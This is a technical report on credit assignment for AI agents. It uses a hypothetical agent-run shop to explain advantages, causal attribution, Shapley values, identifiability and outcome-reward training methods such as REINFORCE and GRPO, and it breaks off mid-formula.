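# Credit assignment for AI agents: attributing real-world outcomes to individual actions

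## The credit assignment problem

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's actions produced a later outcome. It is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions instead of from worked examples. The problem now also arises with AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a large language model, that repeatedly observe something and act on it through software tools.

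Suppose an agent runs a small online shop for three months. It sets prices, picks suppliers, answers customers' emails and buys adverts, several thousand actions in all, and quarterly profit rises 8%, from $10,000 to $10,800. The credit assignment problem is to work out which of those actions, if any, caused the increase. Most of the extra $800 may have come from a price rise in week two, a cheaper supplier, or a prompt apology to a customer who was about to post a bad review. It may also have come mostly from a competitor closing down, which the agent had little to do with.

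Businesses of this kind exist. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* described seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents decided what to stock, how much to charge and which suppliers to use. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that an experiment that began with one machine at the AI company Anthropic grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. The closest research counterpart to the shop is *MerchantBench*, a simulated online store that agents run for 365 days with 26 tools and 98,843 real product records. Agents see supplier events promptly but the results of orders late, so they have to go back to earlier decisions. Across 48 runs with eight language models, the best configuration finished with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Bad planning or lost memory could explain such a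 gap as easily as misjudging which earlier decisions had worked.

### From Minsky to language-model agents

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky posed the credit assignment problem in 1961. A machine playing chess makes a vast number of internal decisions before it wins or loses, and Minsky asked how it could distribute the credit for a win among them. He thought that splitting the credit evenly, a millionth each for a million decisions, worked only where the decisions hardly depended on one another, and that machines built that way could not solve hard problems. His example was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write 64-instruction programs by reinforcing single instructions after each success. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions, such as subroutines. He endorsed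 Allen Newell's remedy, which was to break a problem into subgoals and reinforce each one on its own.

The question has changed little since then. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) collects six later paraphrases of it and concludes that researchers agree on the informal idea but measure it in quite different ways.

Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis was titled *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. His 1988 paper, *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, presented temporal-difference methods, which learn from the change between one prediction and the next, so a learner need not wait for the final result. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had done something similar in 1959. In his 1992 editorial, *The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton named delayed reward and trial-and-error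 search as the two features that most distinguish the field.

The problem arose in stages for language models, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes. From 2022, developers trained chatbots on scores for single responses of around 500 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They then trained reasoning models on whether the final answer was correct, which gave one reward for thousands of tokens. Since 2024, the same kind of training has spread to agents that work over many turns, each made up of one model response and the environment's reply. Zhang found 56 core credit assignment methods for language models up to the end of July 2026. Of these, 21 address reasoning, 31 address agents or both agents and reasoning, and 4 address several agents working together.

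### States, actions and value

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's work as a series of steps $t = 0, 1, \dots, T$. The state $s_t$ is everything about the world at that step that affects what happens next. The action $a_t$ is what the agent does. For a language-model agent, this is usually its whole response in one turn. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and in practice it is the trained model. After an action, the agent may receive a numerical reward $r_t$. The trajectory $\tau$ is the full record of states, actions and rewards from one attempt.

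The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end,

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. In the shop the only reward is the quarter's profit. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is therefore $10,800 from every step, whether the agent was signing a supply contract or correcting a typo. Returns from a single trajectory of this kind cannot tell one action from another.

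Expected returns can. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Their difference is the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which is how much better the action does than the policy's average in the same state. Suppose that in week two the agent either raises the price of its best-selling item, with an expected quarterly profit of $10,400, or leaves it alone, with an expected $10,000. If the policy picks each half the time, $V$ is $10,200 and the price rise has an advantage of $200. If the policy already raises the price nine times in ten, $V$ is $10,360 and the same price rise has an advantage of only $40. The action and its consequences are the same in both cases. What changed is the alternative,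 and credit always depends on one.

The agent has to estimate these averages from experience, and a learned estimate of the value function is called a critic. The advantage is one of roughly ten candidate measures of credit that Pignatelli and colleagues compare. They write that action values are comparatively easy to learn but capture correlation and fail when the environment changes, while measures of causal influence are more robust but much harder to obtain.

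All of this assumes that the agent sees the state. In chess it does. Under partial observation the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, and it has to act on the history $h_t$ of what it has seen and done so far. The shop's agent cannot see a rival's stock or a supplier's debts. If $u$ stands for such hidden facts, the value of a history is an average over what they might be:

$$V^\pi(h) = \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, V^\pi(h,u).$$

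Suppose the agent's record fits two situations equally well. In one, the rival is about to close and a price rise will earn an extra $1,000. In the other, the rival is about to cut its prices and the rise will cost $600. On average the rise is worth $200, which is wrong in both situations. Hidden facts like the rival's plans become a serious problem with the move from reasoning to agents. Zhang treats a single chain of reasoning as fully observed, because the prompt and the tokens so far make up the visible state, but treats agent work as partially observed.

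### Which moment, which agent, which parameter

Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for several questions. The temporal question is which moments mattered, such as which of the shop agent's thousands of actions raised the profit. In *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Griffiths describe it as the question of how taking particular actions in particular states affects later outcomes, usually for every state and action along a trajectory.

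When several agents work together, the problem is to determine which of them contributed to an outcome. If one agent sets prices, another buys stock and a third answers emails, the owner may want to know which of them earned the $800. Even a good answer may not show which of that agent's decisions produced the result. The agents' contributions also depend on each other, since a discount can't increase sales if the buying agent has let stock run out.

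Structural credit assignment is the problem of determining which internal parts of a learner, such as the weights of a neural network, should change. This report does not cover it. The term is used inconsistently, however. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* uses "structural" for an agent's internal components, while Agogino's *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* uses it for assigning credit among multiple agents.

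### Training a policy and diagnosing a run

Credit assignment serves two purposes. A developer training a policy uses it to make actions that tend to turn out well more likely. An engineer or owner looking at one bad quarter uses it to find out what went wrong in that quarter. The same credit estimate can be right for one purpose and wrong for the other.

Suppose the shop's agent switches to a supplier who delivers 95% of the time, saving $500, and fails 5% of the time, costing $2,000. The switch is worth $375 on average, so training should encourage it. If the supplier fails one quarter, it would be correct to attribute the $2,000 loss to the switch. But training the agent on that diagnosis alone, without the successful quarters, would teach it to avoid a good bet.

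Noise affects the two cases very differently. Suppose a certain kind of advert adds $40 to a quarter's profit on average, and quarterly profit has a standard deviation of $1,000. Detecting the $40 effect at two standard errors requires comparing about 5,000 quarters with the advert against 5,000 without it. A simulator can generate that many, so a policy trained only on final profit can slowly learn the effect. A single real shop would need 2,500 years to collect the same data, and the profit figure for any one quarter gives almost no information about the advert's effect.

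Good performance also doesn't show which of an agent's actions were necessary. Pignatelli and colleagues give a small example in which the first action alone decides whether the agent reaches the reward. Any policy that gets the first action right is optimal whatever it does afterwards, so the later actions all count as optimal even though they contribute nothing. A developer who wants only a winning policy doesn't need to separate the necessary action from the rest.

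The cause of a failure may also lie outside the policy. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates the agent, which chooses actions, from its harness, the software that runs the control loop, executes the tools, stores memory and retries after errors. If the harness silently dropped the shop's advert orders, an engineer can fix the code, but training the model on that quarter could teach it that advertising doesn't work.

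### What makes attribution hard

Pignatelli and colleagues group the obstacles under three properties of a task, which they call depth, density and breadth.

Depth is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. In a standard test, an agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door the key opens, and the key helps only if the agent's later actions lead to the door. In other tasks, the steps in between don't affect the outcome, which is simply delayed. Many methods treat closeness in time as a sign of influence, so they favor whatever the agent did last. A supply contract signed in the first week may lower the shop's costs all quarter, but these methods would tend to credit the adverts run on the final afternoon, because they are closest to when profit is measured.

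Low density means that actions have little influence on the outcome, because chance dominates or because only a few rare sequences reach the goal. The survey borrows a formal measure: a task is $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( P(Z \mid s,a) \,\|\, P(Z \mid s) \big) \right] \le \varepsilon .$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The expression measures how much the forecast of the return changes when we learn which action the agent took, under the policy that makes this change largest. When $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the return gives almost no information about the action. This is probably the case for one routine reply among thousands of customer emails. Researchers often confuse such sparsity with delay, but a delayed effect can be strong and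 dependable.

Breadth is the number of different histories that lead to the same outcome. The shop could have gained its 8% through many combinations of higher prices, cheaper stock and better adverts, so perhaps no single decision was necessary. Breadth makes training easier because there are many good policies to find, but it makes attribution harder. The advantage compares an action with its alternatives, and an agent that has settled on one profitable routine stops trying them, so it estimates their returns poorly.

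Getting an agent to try new actions is a separate problem, called exploration. If the agent has never offered free delivery, no credit assignment method can show from its record that free delivery is profitable. Credit assignment starts once the useful experience is in the data. In practice the two problems are hard to tell apart, because a policy that doesn't improve may lack either the right experience or the means to learn from it.

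### How long agent runs are

Longer runs make most of this worse. By Zhang's figures, one answer to a mathematics problem takes from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. An agent's run typically takes 10 to 100 turns or more and routinely uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one setup for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, or less than 0.02 bits per turn over 64 turns.

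Business simulations run far longer. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can stay coherent while operating a simulated vending machine. One run takes about 2,000 interactions, 25 million tokens and five to ten hours, according to the technology site The Decoder. Its successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a full simulated year with adversarial suppliers and averages each model's score over five runs, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens. Five runs may be enough to compare two models' total profits, but they are far too few to isolate the effect of one advert.

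In a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen and colleagues find that a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer, in both training and evaluation. Researchers in both areas have responded by creating signals for individual steps. Chen and colleagues warn that the two sets of signals may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, a mistaken assumption could shape an agent's training and then go unnoticed in its evaluation.

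## What it means for one action to have caused an outcome

The credit of an action is the difference between two expected outcomes, one with the action taken and one with some other action in its place. The rest of the comparison has to match. The agent starts from the same state in both cases and follows the same policy afterwards. In slightly simplified notation, Zhang writes this contrast as

$$\Delta(a;\, q, \rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \;\big|\; z,\; a' \sim q,\; \rho \,\big].$$

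$z$ is the complete state just before the action, including the parts the agent can't see. $R(\tau^{a})$ is the score of the trajectory that follows action $a$. The reference action $a'$ comes from a distribution $q$ that the analyst chooses. $\rho$ covers everything downstream: the agent's later policy, the length of the run, how it is scored and how chance enters. Changing any of these gives a different quantity, but researchers tend to call all of these quantities "credit".

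Suppose that in week two the shop's agent orders 100 extra mugs. Its expected quarterly profit depends on the size of the order and on whether it later advertises the extra stock:

| Mugs ordered | Agent advertises later | Agent does not advertise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 50 | $10,500 | $10,200 |
| 100 | $10,800 | $9,600 |

If the agent goes on to advertise, the order of 100 has a credit of +$800 compared with ordering nothing and +$300 compared with ordering 50. If it doesn't, the credits are −$400 and −$600, respectively. All four figures are correct, so a statement that the order "earned $800" is incomplete unless it specifies the reference action and the later policy.

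Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, note that an agent usually has more than two actions, so it is ambiguous which one to compare with. They compare each action with what would normally have happened under the policy's mix of actions. The difference is the action's advantage. For an agent that orders nothing half the time and 100 mugs the other half, ordering the mugs has an advantage of +$400 with later advertising and −$200 without it.

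The choice of reference can also move credit from one step to another. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) analyzes a 13-step run in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With random behavior as the reference, the credit was nearly even across the steps and tapered off after the door, since even a random agent sometimes reaches a nearby goal by chance. When the reference was instead an agent that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them anyway. The credit went in equal shares to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the reference agent would not have made.

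Subtracting a reference also removes rewards that the action didn't affect. Suppose an agent chooses "up" for 1 point or "down" for 0 at each of ten independent steps, and picks "up" half the time. Choosing "up" at the first step has an expected return of 5.5, of which 4.5 comes from the other nine steps. If the agent later learns to choose "up" at all nine, the expected return rises to 10, although the first action's effect hasn't changed. Its advantage is 0.5 in both cases. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified version of the video game Breakout, where advantages changed less than action values during training. They expect this stability to disappear in environments that branch like a tree, where each action leads somewhere quite different, and much agent work probably fits that description.

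### A good decision with bad luck

An average effect doesn't settle what an action did on one particular occasion. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, use the example of two people who each buy a lottery ticket. One of them wins a million dollars, but their choices of numbers had the same expected value. The paper splits the return $G$ of a single run into three parts:

$$G = V^\pi(s_0) + \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} A_t + \sum_{t} \gamma^{t+1} L_t, \qquad L_t = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - \bar{V}_t .$$

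The first part is the average return from the starting state. $A_t$ is the advantage of the action at step $t$, and these terms are the effect of the agent's choices, or skill. $\bar{V}_t$ is the average value of the next state after that action, so $L_t$ measures how much better or worse the next state turned out than expected, which is luck.

In the earlier example, switching to the cheaper supplier usually saves $500, occasionally loses $2,000, and is worth $375 on average. If the agent switches half the time, the starting value is $187.50 and the switch has an advantage of $187.50, whether or not the supplier then fails. In a quarter when the supplier fails, the luck term is −$2,375, and the three parts add up to the $2,000 loss. In a good quarter, the luck term is +$125, and the total is the $500 saving.

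Still, it would be reasonable to tell an owner who asks why the shop lost $2,000 that the switch caused the loss. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes how philosophers distinguish type causality, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, which concerns particular events, as in "David's smoking caused his cancer". An advantage is a general claim about a kind of situation, while the diagnosis of a failed run is a claim about actual causality.

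The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury law. The switch passes the test if the old supplier would have delivered. But the test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw is not a cause.

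Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$, given a causal model $M$ and background circumstances $u$, under three conditions:

1. Both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ really happened.
2. There is an alternative value $x'$, and a set of other variables $W$ with actual values $w$, such that $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$. In words, if we change $X$ and freeze $W$ at what really occurred, the outcome does not happen.
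3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. No such fact makes Billy's throw a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) reduces the definition to a but-for test conditional on some appropriate further fact. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) writes it as a contrast, "$X = x$ rather than $X = x'$", so actual causation also involves a reference action.

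The choice of facts to freeze can produce misleading results when agents react to each other. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only after seeing the antidote go in. If we freeze the poisoning, the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, yet without the antidote there would have been no poison. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) proposes a definition of causation that accounts for how each agent's action depends on earlier ones. In tests on the card game Goofspiel, correcting for these dependencies changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% under one measure of responsibility and 112% under another.

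Even an analyst who knows every probability may not be able to tell whether an action caused the outcome of a single run. Suppose the old and new suppliers each fail in 5% of quarters, and the new one has just failed. If port strikes cause all the failures, the old supplier would have failed too, and the switch made no difference. If the two suppliers fail independently, the old one would have delivered with 95% probability. Each supplier's failure rate is the same in both cases, so the analyst can't use the rates to tell which case is true. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out more generally that several causal models can fit the same transition probabilities and imply different counterfactuals.

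Li and colleagues settle the matter by convention. Their method reuses the observed randomness as long as the imagined run matches the real one, and draws new, independent randomness wherever the two differ. In the supplier case, this gives the 95% answer even if strikes were the cause. The convention does little harm in training, because the expected policy update is the same, but it could mislead the owner who wants to know about last quarter in particular.

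Average and single-run credit can also disagree about an action that went well. In a test by Li and colleagues, the first action chooses between a skill branch, where the agent's last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, and a luck branch, where a coin flip decides. For a policy that acts at random, both branches are worth 0.5, so the first action has an advantage of zero either way. Zero is correct for this policy, because choosing the skill branch gains nothing when the last action is random, but the paper counts it as an error and holds that a win by skill should bring the first action more credit. Once the policy has learned the right last action, the skill branch is worth 1, and choosing it has an advantage of 0.25 if the agent still picks each branch half the time.

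### A failure that needs two mistakes

Suppose the shop's agent types 1,000 instead of 100 in a stock order, then doesn't read the confirmation email that would have revealed the error. The shop loses $1,000. Avoiding either mistake would have prevented the whole loss. If we blame each mistake for the full amount that avoiding it would have saved, the blame adds up to $2,000 for a $1,000 loss.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game, avoids the double count. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ actions under examination, and let $v(S)$ be the loss when the agent takes only the actions in $S$ as it really did and reference actions replace the rest. The share of action $i$ is

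$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

This amounts to adding the actions one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the loss grows when action $i$ arrives. With two mistakes there are two orders:

| Order of adding | Loss added by the typo | Loss added by the skipped email |
|---|---|---|
| Typo, then skipped email | $0 | $1,000 |
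| Skipped email, then typo | $1,000 | $0 |
| Average | $500 | $500 |

Four axioms determine the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two actions that make the same difference to every combination of the others receive equal shares.
- Null player: an action that never makes a difference receives zero.
- Additivity: if the loss is the sum of two separate losses, each action's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

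The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity. Li and colleagues and Zhang both describe it as the only division that satisfies the first three, but other divisions do too. Suppose the typo alone would have cost $600, the skipped email alone nothing, and both together $1,000. The Shapley shares are $800 for the typo and $200 for the skipped email. A rule that divides the total equally among all actions that ever make a difference gives $500 each and also satisfies the first three axioms. Anyone who rejects additivity has no particular reason to prefer the Shapley shares.

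An equal split can also hide how many mistakes an engineer would have had to fix to prevent the loss. Suppose instead that either mistake alone would have cost the full $1,000. The but-for test now gives each mistake zero credit, because correcting one leaves the other, and the Shapley value again gives each $500. But preventing the loss now takes two fixes, while in the first case it took one. The Halpern–Pearl definition distinguishes the two cases. In Halpern's example, a forest fire follows a lightning strike and a dropped match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause. If either was enough, only the two together are a cause under the 2015 definition.

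Advantages also avoid double counting, but how they divide the loss depends on the sequence of actions and the agent's habits. Suppose the agent makes the typo in 10% of orders and reads the confirmation email 90% of the time. The expected loss is $10 before the order and $100 after the typo. Of the $1,000 loss, $90 is therefore assigned to the typo and $900 to the skipped email, and $10 was already expected. If the agent reads only 10% of its confirmation emails, the typo is assigned $810, the skipped email $100 and the prior expectation $90, even though the mistakes and the loss are the same. This is reasonable for training, since a typo does more harm on average when the agent rarely checks. It seems odd as a verdict on this one order, because the more often the agent skips the email, the less blame each skip receives.

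The main practical drawback of the Shapley value is the number of outcomes it requires. A run with $n$ actions has $2^n$ combinations, about a million for 20 actions and more than $10^{19}$ for 64 turns, and each one requires an outcome that did not occur. Li and colleagues sample a few combinations and simulate them. In a test where success required an unbroken chain of up to 25 correct actions, they used 16 simulated runs for each real one. Their method needed fewer real runs to learn than the methods they compared it with, but it did not reduce the total amount of simulation. On the longest chains the estimates became noisy, because random replacements almost always broke the chain. For a run that nobody can repeat, a Shapley estimate has to rely on guesses about the missing outcomes.

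### When the data determine the answer

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. Zhang gives conditions under which credit is identified by experiment. The experimenter restores the same full state before the action, then runs the agent forward once with the real action and once with a reference action. Both actions must be possible in that state and must mean the same thing each time. The two branches must use the same later policy, stopping point, scoring and treatment of chance. The average difference over many such pairs is then an unbiased estimate of the contrast. Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce noise without changing what the average estimates.

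Feeding the agent the same conversation text again does not restore the full state, which includes warehouse stock and the messages in customers' inboxes. Repeats with fresh randomness also give only an average effect for that state. To learn what would have happened in this one run, the experimenter would have to reproduce the chance events as well, which may be possible in a simulator but not with real customers.

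Without experiments, an analyst has to work from logs of what the agent happened to do. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger of this with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer who finds the sprinkler on can infer something about the season, which also affects how wet and slippery the pavement is, but turning the sprinkler on deliberately gives the farmer no information about the season. The notation $P(Y \mid x)$ describes outcomes among cases where $x$ happened, while $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$ describes outcomes if someone sets $x$.

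Suppose the shop's log covers ten holiday weeks and ten ordinary weeks:

| | Weeks with adverts | Average profit with adverts | Weeks without adverts | Average profit without adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 8 | $1,500 | 2 | $1,450 |
| Ordinary | 2 | $750 | 8 | $700 |

Adverts add $50 to profit in both holiday and ordinary weeks. But profit averages $1,350 in weeks with adverts and $850 in weeks without them, so comparing the two averages makes the effect look like $500. The holidays are a confounder, since they influence both the agent's choice and the profit. Comparing weeks with and without adverts separately for holiday and ordinary weeks gives the correct effect of $50.

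That adjustment depends on two assumptions, exchangeability and positivity. Exchangeability, written $(R^{a}, R^{a'}) \perp A \mid z$, means that among cases with the same recorded state $z$, the choice of action $A$ is unrelated to the potential outcomes $R^{a}$ and $R^{a'}$, the scores that would follow each action whether or not the agent took it. It rules out hidden factors that influence both the action and the outcome. Positivity means that the agent had a real chance of taking either action in that state. If the agent had advertised in every holiday week, the log would contain no holiday weeks without advertising to compare them with.

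Exchangeability is easier to secure for an AI agent than for a human decision-maker, because a log can hold everything the model received before it acted. If it does, the only other influence on the choice is the random draw from the model's policy, which is unrelated to hidden facts such as a rival's plans or a customer's mood. Exchangeability then holds by construction, and comparing the outcomes of different actions under the same record gives an effect averaged over the hidden facts consistent with that record. In practice, logs omit inputs such as a screenshot, a memory file or an instruction the owner typed partway through. Positivity is often the harder condition, because a well-trained policy may choose the same action 999 times in 1,000, leaving few cases of the alternatives.

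Pan and colleagues can treat the advantage as a causal effect without this machinery because they assume that the agent observes the full state and that there are no confounders. They expect partially observed problems to need more sophisticated treatment.

### The hidden coin

Zhang gives a small example in which the log does not determine even the sign of the credit. A hidden fair coin $Z$ comes up 0 or 1. The visible history is always the same, the agent's action always matches the coin ($A = Z$), and the reward is always 1.

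Suppose customers complain to the shop in identical words, and $Z = 1$ if the customer is angry. The agent hears the tone of voice, but the log keeps only the text. The agent offers angry customers a refund ($A = 1$) and sends calm ones a standard reply ($A = 0$). The reward is 1 if the customer stays, and so far every customer has stayed. $R^0$ is the reward if the agent sends the standard reply, and $R^1$ is the reward if it offers the refund. In the tables below, an asterisk marks an outcome that never happened and so is not in the log.

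In the first world, a refund keeps everyone, and the standard reply loses angry customers:

| Customer | Action taken | $R^0$ | $R^1$ | Effect of refund, $R^1 - R^0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm ($Z=0$) | Standard reply | 1 | 1* | 0 |
| Angry ($Z=1$) | Refund | 0* | 1 | +1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |

In the second world, the standard reply keeps everyone, and an unexpected refund makes calm customers suspicious enough to leave:

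| Customer | Action taken | $R^0$ | $R^1$ | Effect of refund, $R^1 - R^0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm ($Z=0$) | Standard reply | 1 | 0* | −1 |
| Angry ($Z=1$) | Refund | 1* | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Both worlds produce the same log, in which half the entries are "standard reply, customer stayed" and half are "refund, customer stayed". No one could tell the worlds apart from this log, even with a million more entries, a better statistical method or a more capable model. Adding the customers' moods to the log would restore exchangeability but not positivity, because the agent has never offered a calm customer a refund or sent an angry one the standard reply.

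A small experiment would settle which of the two worlds is the real one. Suppose the owner flipped a coin for each of 40 customers to choose the reply. In the first world, all of the customers who got refunds would stay, as would about half of those who got the standard reply. In the second world, the results would be reversed.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Zhang sorts the evidence for credit into four grades, each of which supports a different kind of claim:

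| Evidence | What the analyst does | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Executed intervention | Restores the state and runs both actions | The average effect of the action in that state, for the stated reference and later policy |
| Adjusted observation | Compares logged cases with the same recorded state | The same effect, if exchangeability and positivity hold |
| Model-based guess | Has a model imagine the run with another action | What would happen according to that model |
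| Prediction | Forecasts the outcome, or has a model score the step | How actions and outcomes go together in the data |

A critic can forecast outcomes as accurately as its information allows and still misjudge an action's effect. If it is given only whether the shop advertised, the best possible forecast of weekly profit will lead it to value an advert at $500, although the effect is $50. A model-based guess can be wrong because the model is wrong. If the analyst asks a language model how a calm customer would react to a refund, the analyst must rely on its answer to choose between the two worlds above, because the shop's log contains nothing that could correct it.

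The weaker grades can still be useful because reruns take a lot of resources, and a rough score for every step may train a policy better than exact scores for a few. Zhang recommends checking critics and model judges against real reruns on a sample of cases before treating their scores as causal. Hidden state, meaning facts that affect the outcome but are missing from the log, has received less attention than other obstacles. In an audit of 42 methods for language models, 32 included some response to the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps, while 10 addressed hidden state.

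## Giving every action the same score

The simplest way to train an agent on outcomes is to give every action in an attempt the same score, without working out which ones mattered. Training makes every action more likely if the attempt goes well and less likely if it goes badly. The shop agent's supply contract and its corrected typo therefore get the same score. The agent can still learn, because an action that makes no difference turns up about equally often in good and bad attempts, so its scores cancel out over many attempts.

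### REINFORCE

The computer scientist Ronald Williams published the standard version of this method, REINFORCE, in 1992. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $R(\tau)$ for the outcome reward, the single score of a whole attempt. The aim is to raise the average score,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau), \qquad P_\theta(\tau) = w(\tau) \prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

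The factor $w(\tau)$ covers everything the environment contributes, such as customers' replies and supplier failures. The product covers the agent's own choices, given the history $h_t$ it has seen so far, and only this part depends on $\theta$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. This gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \Big].$$

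Each term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make one action more likely. All of these directions get the same weight, $R(\tau)$. The environment's probabilities don't appear in the formula, so a developer can use it without a model of the environment or access to its hidden state.

Raw scores make poor weights. If every quarter ends in a profit of around $10,000, every action gets a large push upward, including the bad ones. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average score of past attempts, and use $R(\tau) - b$ as the weight. This leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1:

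$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Take the earlier price rise, which leads to a profit of $10,400 against $10,000 for leaving the price alone, and ignore luck. The agent picks each option half the time. The table shows how far one attempt pushes the agent toward raising the price, measured on the log-odds of that choice:

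| What the agent did | Profit | Push without a baseline | Push with a baseline of $10,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the price | $10,400 | +5,200 | +100 |
| Left it alone | $10,000 | −5,000 | +100 |
| Average | $10,200 | +100 | +100 |

Both versions push the agent toward the price rise by 100 on average. Without the baseline, that average is the difference between two much larger opposing pushes, so an unlucky run of attempts could easily push the agent away from the price rise.

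### GRPO and a group of four attempts

A good baseline should reflect how hard the task is. One option is a learned critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the group's average serves as the baseline. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, write the score for attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ as

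$$\hat{A}_{i} = \frac{R(\tau_i) - \mathrm{mean}\{R(\tau_1), \dots, R(\tau_G)\}}{\mathrm{std}\{R(\tau_1), \dots, R(\tau_G)\}}$$

and give it to every token in the attempt.

Suppose the shop's agent makes four attempts at a restocking order in a simulator, and a program checks whether the order is correct. Only the first attempt succeeds. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

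| Attempt | Checks the stock first | Greets the supplier | Correct order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | +1.73 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | −0.58 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | −0.58 |
| 4 | No | No | No | −0.58 |

Suppose the second attempt failed only because the supplier's website crashed. GRPO still penalizes the stock check in that attempt. Across all four attempts, checking the stock gets a total score of +1.15. Greeting the supplier had nothing to do with the result but gets the same total, so these four attempts don't distinguish the two actions.

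The group average includes the attempt being scored. This only shrinks the difference between that attempt's reward and the average of the others, since $R_i - \bar{R} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - \bar{R}_{-i})$, where $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much each task counts. The only success in 16 attempts gets a score of +3.87, while the only success in two gets +1.

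The update then turns each score into a term for every token $t$ of attempt $i$,

$$u_{i,t} = \min\big\{ \hat{A}_i\, \rho_{i,t},\;\; \hat{A}_i\, \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t};\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon) \big\},$$

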